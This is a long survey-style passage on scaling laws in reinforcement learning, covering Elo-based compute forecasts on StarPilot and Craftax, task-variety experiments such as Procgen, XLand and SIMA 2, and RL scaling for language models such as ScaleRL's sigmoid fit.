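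A more basic limitation is that intrinsic performance can't by itself forecast an agent's score. By definition, it equals the compute spent on an ideal training run, so a well-designed agent trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP will have an intrinsic performance of $10^{20}$ FLOP, however many points it scores. Converting intrinsic performance into points requires a table of scores from existing agents, which stops at the best of them. The law can still predict how networks of untested sizes would perform within the known range. On StarPilot, for example, it implies that an infinitely wide network would match the largest real one in about half as many steps.

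In some games another measure does follow a simple curve and can be extended. An agent in CoinRun either collects a coin or doesn't, and the ratio of failures to successes falls smoothly, by a factor of 2.5 to 3 for each tenfold increase in compute. For Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. It fitted well at first but fell below the curve for the best agents, perhaps because networks of this type have a maximum skill. Two formulas that include such a maximum gave estimates of about 35 and 54 TrueSkill points. The researchers had too little data near the top, where a forecaster would need it, to choose between them.

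Work on value-based reinforcement learning has run into the same obstacle. These methods learn to estimate the long-run reward of each action and can reuse stored experience. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reported that fits to small runs extrapolate reliably to larger amounts of data and compute. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) extended this to networks of different sizes on simulated robot tasks. They fixed a target score and predicted how much experience an agent would need to reach it, given its network size and the number of updates per step of experience. Averaged over four tasks, the predictions were off by 10 per cent for the combinations of network size and update rate used in the fit, and by 18 per cent for combinations outside that range.

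That is accurate enough for planning a training run, but the target is a score that agents have already reached. Fu and colleagues thought a general law across scores was impossible because scores can be arbitrary and uneven, so they extrapolated over the total budget for compute and data. The fitted exponents also varied between tasks. Their formula includes a minimum amount of experience that a larger network or more frequent updates can't remove, so for some goals extra compute may not replace more time in the environment.

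### Testing predictions on StarPilot and Craftax

Few of these studies had checked whether a curve fitted to runs that use little compute predicts the performance of runs that use much more. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, October 2026), from Google DeepMind, reported such a test. The researchers used StarPilot and Craftax, and trained every agent from scratch with A2C, a fairly simple algorithm in which an agent learns a policy together with an estimate of future reward.

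The researchers measure performance by adapting Elo ratings to single-player games. Every agent plays the same 1,024 held-out levels. For each pair of agents and each level, the agent with the higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win for both. They then fit Elo ratings to the win rates and set a random policy's rating to zero. Since only the order of the scores matters, it makes no difference if some points are much easier to earn than others.

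Before fitting a law for performance, Zheng and colleagues had to make sure that agents at every budget trained about as well as they could. Otherwise the curve might only have reflected how well the runs were tuned. They tried 49 combinations of learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) and batch size (the amount of experience behind each adjustment) for several network sizes and up to seven budgets. They then used power laws fitted to budgets of up to $10^{16}$ FLOP to predict good settings for $10^{17}$. Agents trained with the predicted settings scored 32.0 on StarPilot and 63.5 on Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings found by searching.

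To find the best network size, they next trained networks of several sizes, ten times each, at each of five budgets between $10^{15}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP, and fitted a parabola to the ratings at each budget. The parabola's peak gives the best size and the best rating for that budget. The best size, measured in FLOP per step of the game, grew with compute to the power 0.44 on StarPilot and 0.43 on Craftax. At $10^{18}$ FLOP, the best size predicted by these power laws was too high by 31 per cent on StarPilot and 3 per cent on Craftax. The larger error lowered the rating by only about 8 Elo points, because many sizes near the best one do almost equally well.

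The best ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$\text{StarPilot: Elo} = 241 \log_{10} C - 3186$$

$$\text{Craftax: Elo} = 224 \log_{10} C - 1987$$

Zheng and colleagues fitted both lines on budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP. They compared the predictions with the best result at $10^{18}$ FLOP and with the result of a single large training configuration at $10^{19}$ FLOP, a hundred times the largest budget in the fit.

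| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Prediction minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | $10^{18}$ | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 |
| StarPilot | $10^{19}$ | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 |
| Craftax | $10^{18}$ | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 |
| Craftax | $10^{19}$ | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 |

An overestimate of 80 points is small, especially for a hundredfold extrapolation in reinforcement learning. An agent as good as the prediction would beat the real one on about 61 per cent of levels, compared with 50 per cent if the two were equal. According to the fitted lines, the real agents performed like agents with a little under half their compute.

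It is less reassuring that the lines overestimated the improvement on both games. The researchers trained networks of the size their law recommended at $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. With this last tenfold increase in compute, scores rose by 210 points on StarPilot, where the lines implied 241, and by 123 on Craftax, little more than half the implied 224. This could mean that the curve is starting to flatten, or that the recommended size or settings were less suitable at $10^{19}$ FLOP, where the researchers tried only one configuration. Training agents at $10^{20}$ FLOP would help to settle the question.

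Predictions from raw scores were much worse. On StarPilot, a line through the average scores fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly. On Craftax, the line didn't fit even the small runs, and its prediction for $10^{18}$ FLOP was badly wrong. The agents and levels were the same, so the failure came from the scoring and not from irregular training.

The large Craftax run also set a record, reaching 54.0 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6 per cent for the best earlier published result. Matthews and colleagues had found in 2024 that existing methods made little progress on the game, and in November 2025 *Multi-Agent Craftax* still described it as unsolved, with the best agent averaging 18 per cent. That agent, Gautier Hamon's *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, used a transformer, the network design behind most language models, and got as far as the third floor.

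Zheng and colleagues got past it with a simple algorithm and 135 billion steps of experience, compared with 4 billion for the previous record. A human player, taking about five steps a second, would need more than 850 years to play that many. One of the game's designers completed every achievement in about five hours of play, though with thorough knowledge of the rules and unlimited time to think. The record is good evidence that a well-planned increase in compute can overcome what looked like a failure of method. It doesn't show any improvement in learning from limited experience, which an agent would need in settings where centuries of practice can't be simulated.

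Elo ratings also have a drawback, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A rating compares an agent with the others in the league and has no direct connection to the task. A reader can't tell from a Craftax rating of 2,186 which floors the agent can reach or whether it could finish the game. A forecaster could add a skilled human's results to the league and calculate where the line reaches that rating, but the line would have to stay straight well beyond the agents already trained. Reaching that rating would also show only that the agent outscores the human on most levels, and it could still fail badly on the rest.

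### When larger networks do worse

Larger networks aren't always better, even with enough compute to train them, though the extrapolations above assume they are. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) trained AlphaZero agents on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture each other's seeds. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, after which larger networks played worse. Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so the agents had not simply reached perfect play.

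The researchers attribute the reversal to how the games end. In Connect Four, the board fills up and the game can end in very many different positions. In checkers and Oware, the board empties, so games that began quite differently end in the same few positions. Some late positions therefore occur as often as common openings. In Oware, the largest networks became steadily better at judging the end of the game, but late in training they forgot part of what they had learned about the opening. The loss outweighs the gain, because a simple search can handle the last few moves and the opening often decides the game. The evidence for checkers is less clear, and removing all the late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware.

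In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that a larger network beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOP, fell behind at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and led again at $10^{15}$. They trace this to the game's first floor, where the way down is open from the start. On most floors, the player must first defeat at least eight enemies to open it. The first-floor entrance is surrounded by stone and hard to reach, so agents learn to fight first. Later they discover how to enter the dungeon, which is worth more, and stop fighting.

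Zheng and colleagues conjecture that an agent that gives up one skill for another doesn't need a bigger network, because it can reuse the capacity it already has. At that stage, they suggest, the smaller network has the advantage because it can train on more experience with the same compute. The agents' achievements fit this explanation, since at $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP they began to enter the dungeon and at the same time defeated fewer enemies.

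They connect it to a problem that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had analysed in a much simpler setting. Suppose an agent must learn two skills with one network, and succeeds at one of them with probability $J$. In reinforcement learning the agent learns from its own successes, so the learning signal for that skill is proportional to $J(1-J)$, which is close to zero both when the agent has almost mastered the skill and when it hardly ever succeeds. If the two skills compete for the same parameters, the one that starts ahead improves and makes the other worse. By the time the agent has mastered the first skill, the second produces almost no signal, and progress stalls for a long time. If the agent is shown the right answers instead, the signal is proportional to $1-J$, which is largest when the agent succeeds least often, and Schaul and colleagues found no such plateaus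 in that case.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single law may not hold for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments. How performance scales depends on how an environment's rewards and rules interact with the learning algorithm, and a different algorithm might not show the same reversal. The reversal happened at budgets below those used to fit the Craftax Elo line, and the line still gave useful predictions at much larger ones. But Zheng and colleagues knew about the reversal because they had trained agents on both sides of it, so they left the $10^{14}$ FLOP runs out of their fits for the Craftax training settings. A forecaster who extrapolates beyond the largest existing agent has no comparable way to find out whether another change of skills will occur.

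The risk may grow with the number of skills an agent has to learn. Schaul and colleagues extended their example from two competing skills to as many as eight. With eight, learning passed through several plateaus, and each took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before.

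## Experiments that widen the range of tasks

Each agent in those experiments trained on a single game. Its scaling curve shows how much compute it takes to play that game better, but a general agent must also handle tasks it never trained on. To measure how much compute that ability takes, researchers have to vary how many tasks an agent trains on, or how much the tasks differ, and then test it on new ones.

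### More levels, rooms and objects

The simplest way to add variety is to keep the game and change the level. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) did this with the 16 Procgen games, which they introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside the set. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets scored much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

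Every agent practised for 200 million steps regardless of how many levels it had, which is about 2 million steps per level for a set of 100 and 20,000 for a set of 10,000. Within one game, agents with more levels did better on new ones without any extra training. In many games, larger sets eventually raised scores on the training levels too, perhaps because some levels prepared the agent for others. But Cobbe and colleagues fitted no formula to these results, and a new level has the same rules, controls and goal as the old ones.

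*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) does give a formula, for robot arms. The researchers recorded people doing simple jobs with a hand-held gripper and trained a robot to imitate them. The two main jobs were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The number of training locations, objects or location-object pairs, $X$, ranged from 1 to 32. Testers then scored the robot on new ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The shortfall from a perfect score $S$ followed a power law,

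$$1 - S = kX^{-a}.$$

For the mouse task, 32 pairs gave a score of about 0.93, and the formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. Using 37 times as many pairs would then shrink the shortfall about sevenfold, so $a$ is roughly 0.5, and halving the shortfall takes about four times as many pairs. The fit uses six data points, and the researchers did not test the prediction.

The researchers also measured how many demonstrations each pair of room and object needed. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Beyond that point, adding a new room and object helps more than adding another demonstration in an old room. This result can guide how to divide data collection between variety and repetition, but only for variety within one job. Each robot policy performed a single job, and the researchers thought that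 studying generalization across jobs would take data from thousands of them. The robot also depended on a pretrained vision network. When the team trained the same network from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

### More tasks in XLand

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) came closer to the experiment that Meulemans and colleagues had proposed. The team extended XLand with rules for what happens when objects meet. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at each task and remembers the earlier trials, but its network does not change during the test.

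The team tested the agent, AdA, on 1,000 new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. A score of 1 means AdA earned as much reward as an agent given further training on the test tasks.

| What the team varied | Range | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Network size (transformer parameters) | 6 million to 265 million | Scores rose along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales |
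| Effective memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Scores rose in a similar way |
| Number of tasks available for training | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially with the larger network |
| Complexity of the tasks | Two pools of equal size | Low complexity limited the benefit of a larger network |

The straight line for network size means that the shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters. From the smallest network to the largest, the median score rose from about 0.49 to 0.65 after one trial and from about 0.77 to 0.95 after 13 trials, as read from the chart. These scores give exponents of about 0.1 and 0.4, so size mainly improved the agent's ability to learn during the test. The paper describes the range of sizes as three orders of magnitude, but it runs from 6 million to 265 million parameters, a factor of only 44, which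 is too narrow to establish a power law.

This is also not a scaling law for compute. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones used more compute, and at equal compute the largest was not always the best. The largest network also learned almost nothing unless it began by imitating a smaller agent that had already trained.

There is even less evidence on the number of tasks. The team compared only two pools, which is too few to show the shape of a curve. Pool size also overstates how many tasks an agent tries. In its main single-player run, AdA trained for 100 billion steps with a pool of 25 billion tasks. Since every trial lasts at least 75 steps, it could have practised at most about 5 per cent of them.

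### Learning from recorded play

Researchers have fitted loss against compute for agents that learn from recordings, as they have for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained models on 8.6 years of human play of *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game. Some models predicted the next image on the screen, and others the player's next action. For each type, they estimated how the best network size grows with compute.

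| What the model predicts | How it receives each image | Exponent for best size | Growth in best size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| Next image | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| Next action | 540 tokens | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| Next action | One summary of the whole image | 0.66 | 4.6 times |

The game and the players are the same in every row, but the exponent doubles between the last two rows because of how the network takes in images. The exponent also depends on the fitting method, as a second method gives 0.47 instead of 0.66 for the last row.

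Pearce and colleagues fitted scaling laws to one model design, then used that design to train an image-predicting model of 894 million parameters with ten times the compute of the runs behind the fit. Its loss, size and amount of data agreed closely with the forecast. Loss does not directly measure how well an agent plays, but when the researchers reanalysed earlier results from Atari games and the dungeon game NetHack, they found that reward rose consistently as loss fell, with correlations stronger than −0.94. However, the scaling laws were fitted to data from only one game, *Bleeding Edge*, so they cannot be used to estimate how much more compute a second or a hundredth game would take.

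### Pretrained agents in unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind (2026) says the aim of its games research has shifted from mastering a game with a clear objective to acting in any game world as a person would. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built to do this. The agent is a version of the company's Gemini model that sees the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of human players and then through RL, in seven commercial video games and three research environments.

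The team measured SIMA 2's success rate in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who had played other video games but never these two succeeded at their first attempt on about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample from ASKA. The SIMA Team considered the agent close to such beginners but warned against a direct comparison, because people more often failed by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly. People also learned the basics within two or three tasks.

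Pretraining alone was not enough. Without training on game actions, the small Gemini model behind SIMA 2 succeeded on 3.2 per cent of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger Gemini model on 7.0 per cent. SIMA 1 was trained on game actions but learned language from scratch, and it transferred poorly. Pretraining and game training evidently work better together, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed, because SIMA 2 also had new kinds of training data and one more game. The comparison also doesn't show how much compute generality requires. Measuring that would require training versions of the agent on two, five and eight games, with the same base model and the same total practice.

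Even so, transfer to an unseen game is notable. The games researcher Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, said that earlier attempts to train one system on several games had failed. He added that the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

Robot models also combine a pretrained model with training on physical actions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a version in July that controls a robot's whole body, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) followed in November with one intended to be more dexterous and reliable. More virtual worlds are becoming available too. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the successor to the program that had generated photorealistic test scenes for SIMA 2. Such a program could give an agent nearly unlimited variety,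 but a large network has to produce every scene, so simulation could take up much of the compute.

### More environments for language-model agents

An environment for a language model can be a program that sets problems and checks the answers, or a set of software tools with tasks to complete using them. Developers can build hundreds of these environments, which makes it much easier to vary how many an experiment uses.

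Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 environments by hand, with tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of them, with the same training set-up each time, and tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Every model did better on these problems as the number of training environments grew. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on only one lacked variety rather than data, much like the Procgen agents trained on few levels.

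In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues took a small model whose earlier RL had stopped producing gains. About 1,100 GPU-hours of training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing on the original data for 3,600 GPU-hours had added only 0.49 points, so the gain per GPU-hour was more than 20 times as large with the new environments. Variety doesn't explain all of this difference, because the new training also adjusted the difficulty of the problems as the model improved, and the model had already learned most of what it could from the old data.

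*Agent-World* (2026) covers a wider range, training models to use software tools in anywhere from 0 to 1,978 environments. The average score over four kinds of test rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent. It rose fastest over the first 500 environments, and the gains shrank after that. Roughly half of the average gain came from web search, where scores rose from 7 to 47 per cent, so a curve fitted to the average would depend heavily on the choice of tests.

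*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, on the grounds that going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second would have helped less even if every environment were equally valuable. The paper suggests that later environments overlap with earlier ones, which is plausible but needs a better test.

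### The missing unit of variety

A commenter on the 2021 proposal asked for the exchange rate between the diversity of problems and the number of examples of each. If tasks came in standard units, researchers could fit it. Suppose the shortfall on new tasks were

$$aM^{-\alpha} + bK^{-\beta},$$

where $M$ is the number of training tasks, $K$ is the amount of practice on each, and total compute is proportional to $M \times K$. The best number of tasks would then grow as compute to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If the two exponents were equal, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many tasks and practise each 3.2 times as much.

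$M$ counts environments but doesn't measure how much they differ. Adding 500 slightly altered copies to a collection of 500 environments doubles $M$ and teaches the agent almost nothing new, whereas adding 500 very different environments might help a great deal. The fitted $\alpha$ therefore depends as much on how developers assembled the collection as on the learning algorithm. Counts of ten video games, 256 puzzles and 25 billion XLand tasks also have no common scale.

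According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts at a fixed set of tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, or building worlds with new rules. The paper argues that general agents need worlds with new rules, because the performance of language agents often collapses when the rules change. Difficulty is also hard to compare across environments. Zeng and colleagues gave each environment its own difficulty levels, and after the same training the models had reached level 12 in some environments but were still at level 0 in others.

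The commenter suggested starting with artificial data, where the experimenter controls the variety. The experimenter would write many short random programs, train models on sequences produced by different numbers of them, and measure how many more sequences a model needs to make up for having fewer programs. For real data, they proposed checking whether different parts of a network are needed to fit different parts of the data. If one small part of the network can fit nearly everything, the data are not very diverse. Neither idea has become a standard measure.

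### What became of the 2021 experiment

Researchers have carried out several pieces of the proposed experiment, mostly for other reasons.

| Part of the 2021 proposal | Closest work | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Many unseen test tasks, scored on a common scale | Adaptive Agents Team | Done, including scores for the harder tasks |
| Larger or more complex worlds | Jones's Hex boards; Adaptive Agents Team | Seven board sizes in one game; two levels of complexity in XLand |
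| More games or goals | Adaptive Agents Team; Zeng and colleagues | Two pools in XLand; four sets of language-model environments |
| More possible actions, or more players | None known | AdA had one-player and two-player versions, but other settings differed too |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed standard | Jones's Hex boards | One game only |
| One formula for all the dimensions | None known | Not attempted |

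The most important gap is in the fifth row. Studies with varied tasks usually train agents for a fixed time and report the score, whereas Meulemans and colleagues wanted to fix a target score and record the compute needed to reach it. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether doubling the variety of tasks doubles the compute needed to train a competent agent, multiplies it by ten or, as in Procgen, hardly changes it.

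No published study appears to have run the full design, in XLand-MiniGrid or elsewhere, although the small version is now feasible. At the speed XLand-MiniGrid's developer reported, eight GPUs could give each of the 625 combinations 10 billion steps in about ten days. Larger networks would take longer, and each combination would need repeated runs at several network sizes. The result would apply only to agents that learn from scratch in a grid world. For agents like SIMA 2, the experimenter would also have to vary the amount of pretraining, since a base model that can already recognize a campfire needs less practice to find one in a new game.

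## Experiments with reinforcement learning on language models

Current agents, like SIMA 2, typically start as pretrained models, and RL adds to the abilities they gained from the compute used in earlier training. Experiments on language models are therefore the closest available evidence of how much such agents would improve with more RL compute.

The RL stage used to be small compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. But it also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

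In most of the experiments, the model receives a problem, usually in mathematics because a program can check the answer, and makes several attempts at it. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, then calculates each attempt's weight in the update by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

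### ScaleRL and the sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the outcome of a long RL run from its early part. They worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of these, and every 100 training steps they measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at the held-out problems that were correct. Over more than 400,000 GPU-hours of trials, they found that the pass rate $R$ of a stable run follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in compute $C$:

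$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches but never reaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

Their longest run had a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, a steepness of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. With these values, the formula gives the following progress.

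| RL so far (GPU-hours) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000, and the later results stayed close to the prediction. No earlier study had forecast an RL run on a language model at close to this scale. But the model had already made 93 per cent of its total gain, according to the fitted curve, before the forecast began. The second 50,000 hours could add at most about 3 percentage points to the pass rate, and the team allows an error of 2 points either way in any fitted ceiling. The forecast therefore mainly tested whether the pass rate would level off where predicted. The same is true of the team's forecasts from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours with its standard recipe and from 16,000 to 45,000 with a larger model, which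 both began at about 90 per cent of the gain.

Getting the plateau right was still an achievement, because the usual formula, a power law, got it wrong. When fitted to the same 50,000 hours, the power law put the ceiling at 100 per cent, or at 74 per cent if the fit left out the first 5,000 hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5 per cent either way. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the team fitted it to data from 30,000 to 60,000 hours, which left little to predict.

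### What moves the ceiling

The 100,000-hour run used large batches. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the law to runs with ScaleRL, their standard recipe, and with other variations on it.

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
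| Larger base model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer attempts and larger batches raise the ceiling on the pass rate but slow progress towards it. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 79 per cent of its eventual gain, while the run with longer attempts has made only 18 per cent of its own. Comparing the two by pass rate alone at that point would favour the standard run, which has the lower ceiling. The larger base model clearly has the highest ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute, though that comparison leaves out the larger model's pretraining.

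Some of the choices that moved the ceiling look like minor engineering. In an early version of the recipe, doing the model's last calculation step at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Changing the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) also made a large difference. With DAPO, a popular loss function, the ceiling also depended heavily on a threshold that limits how far the model can move in one update. How to average over tokens and attempts, how to scale the rewards, and whether to penalise long answers mostly affected the speed. The paper is inconsistent about the method for updating the model while it is still generating attempts. The abstract lists it among the choices that affect speed, but an appendix lists it among the few that shift the ceiling.

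These effects depend on one another. When the team started from the full recipe and undid one change at a time, the ceiling moved by no more than about 2 points. The precision fix, which had earlier added 9 points, now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it helped again with Llama 4 Scout. A ceiling measured with one recipe may therefore depend more on a flaw in that recipe than on the model.

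Part of the speedup came from keeping chips busy that would otherwise have been idle, which reduces GPU-hours but not FLOP. So to convert the curve into FLOP, a forecaster has to know how fully each run used its chips.

### Model size, and a law without a ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a much wider range of base models. They ran RL on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and more than 50,000 maths problems. Instead of the pass rate they tracked the error rate $L$, the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong. For a model with $N$ billion parameters they found

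$$\log L = E(N) - k(N)\log C, \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

The error rate falls as a power of compute, and the exponent $k$ rises with model size towards a limit, $K_{\max}$. For the base models with up to 32 billion parameters, the fit gave $K_{\max} = 0.152$ and $N_0 = 17.4$.

| Parameters | Exponent $k$ | Fall in the error rate for 10 times the RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
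| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% |

The last row is a prediction, and the 72-billion-parameter model's actual progress matched it closely. But the formula doesn't supply $E(N)$, which sets the level of the line, so a forecaster would still have to measure it for each new model. According to the fit, ten times the compute would cut the error rate of any model in this family, however large, by at most 30 per cent.

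The team repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models and found that the same formula fitted just as well. They took this as evidence that the law does not depend on the design of the model. However, the constants in the formula do depend on it. If the fitted lines continued, halving the error rate would take about 800 times the compute for the largest Qwen model tuned to follow instructions, and about 36,000 times for the largest Llama model. With constants this different, the shared formula is of limited use for estimating compute.

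Under a power law, enough compute can also bring the error rate as close to zero as one likes, whereas under the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues it levels off well above zero. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues describe a second formula for their data, with an S-shaped curve and some error that RL never removes. When fitted to the first 30 per cent of each run, this formula also predicted the rest well, so their data are compatible with either kind of law.

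RL on mathematics improved scores on other maths tests but barely improved them on coding and science, and some of the larger models became worse at logic puzzles. Hilton and colleagues had used a measure called intrinsic performance to put different games on one scale. Tan and colleagues looked for an equivalent for large language models and did not find one, so their constants hold only for their own test problems.

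### How much depends on pretraining

To count the compute of both stages together, we need a law that connects them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because it was feasible to vary both stages there. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. The model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

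Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the pass rate followed

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - 20),$$

where $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute in FLOP. The first term is the pass rate after $10^{20}$ FLOP of RL, and the pretraining loss ranked the models on it almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). The second term, $g$, is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grew mainly with the amount of pretraining data.

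Better pretraining therefore reduces the RL compute needed to reach a given score in two ways, and the savings multiply. It raises the score at a given amount of RL compute, and it increases the gain from each further tenfold increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model reaches 40 per cent after $10^{20}$ FLOP of RL and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while a better-pretrained model reaches 50 per cent after the same amount and gains 8. To get to 60 per cent, the first model needs $10^{24}$ FLOP of RL and the second about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$, less than a five-hundredth as much.

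The best split of a compute budget between pretraining and RL therefore depends on the size of the budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute grew. Using their fitted law, Shen and colleagues calculated that the best share is about 20 per cent at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the right choice, and 28 per cent where a 680-million-parameter model does. Starting RL too early, from a weakly pretrained model, wasted compute.

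The team saw the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They saved the model at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then trained each saved version with RL on maths problems. This is encouraging, but in both experiments the pretraining data were largely about the subject of the RL. A general model's pretraining loss is an average over every kind of text, so it may be less accurate at predicting how much RL will improve the model at any one kind of work.

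Skills that pretraining leaves out take a lot of compute to add afterwards. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that further training of the whole model adds missing retrieval and reasoning skills only if it lasts about as long as pretraining did. In its 8-billion-parameter models, the ability to combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step began to appear only after a trillion tokens, even in the simplest case.

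Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it already could. In the chess experiment, RL did some of both. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that the model had given a probability below 5 per cent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt rose steadily with RL, while for the larger models the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed. More pretraining raised the latter more than RL did. The benefit of RL compute therefore depends on whether an agent gets one attempt at a task or many.

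### How the problems change the curve

Even with the base model fixed, the choice of problems affects how RL scales. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Zhoujun Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how a developer should divide a fixed number of attempts. The total is the number of problems per update times the attempts per problem times the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, a total of about a million attempts allows either 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem or 64 updates with 512 attempts per problem.

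With few attempts per problem, the model improved quickly but soon levelled off, while with more attempts it kept improving for longer. The best number of attempts rose with the compute budget up to a limit. The limit was 512 on problems that the base model solved between 30 and 60 per cent of the time, and raising the number to 2,048 brought no further improvement. The limit was lower on problems that the base model solved at most 6 per cent of the time, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model never solved. It was also lower with 500 training problems instead of 6,000, because the model began to overfit. The limit also differed among the three base models tested.

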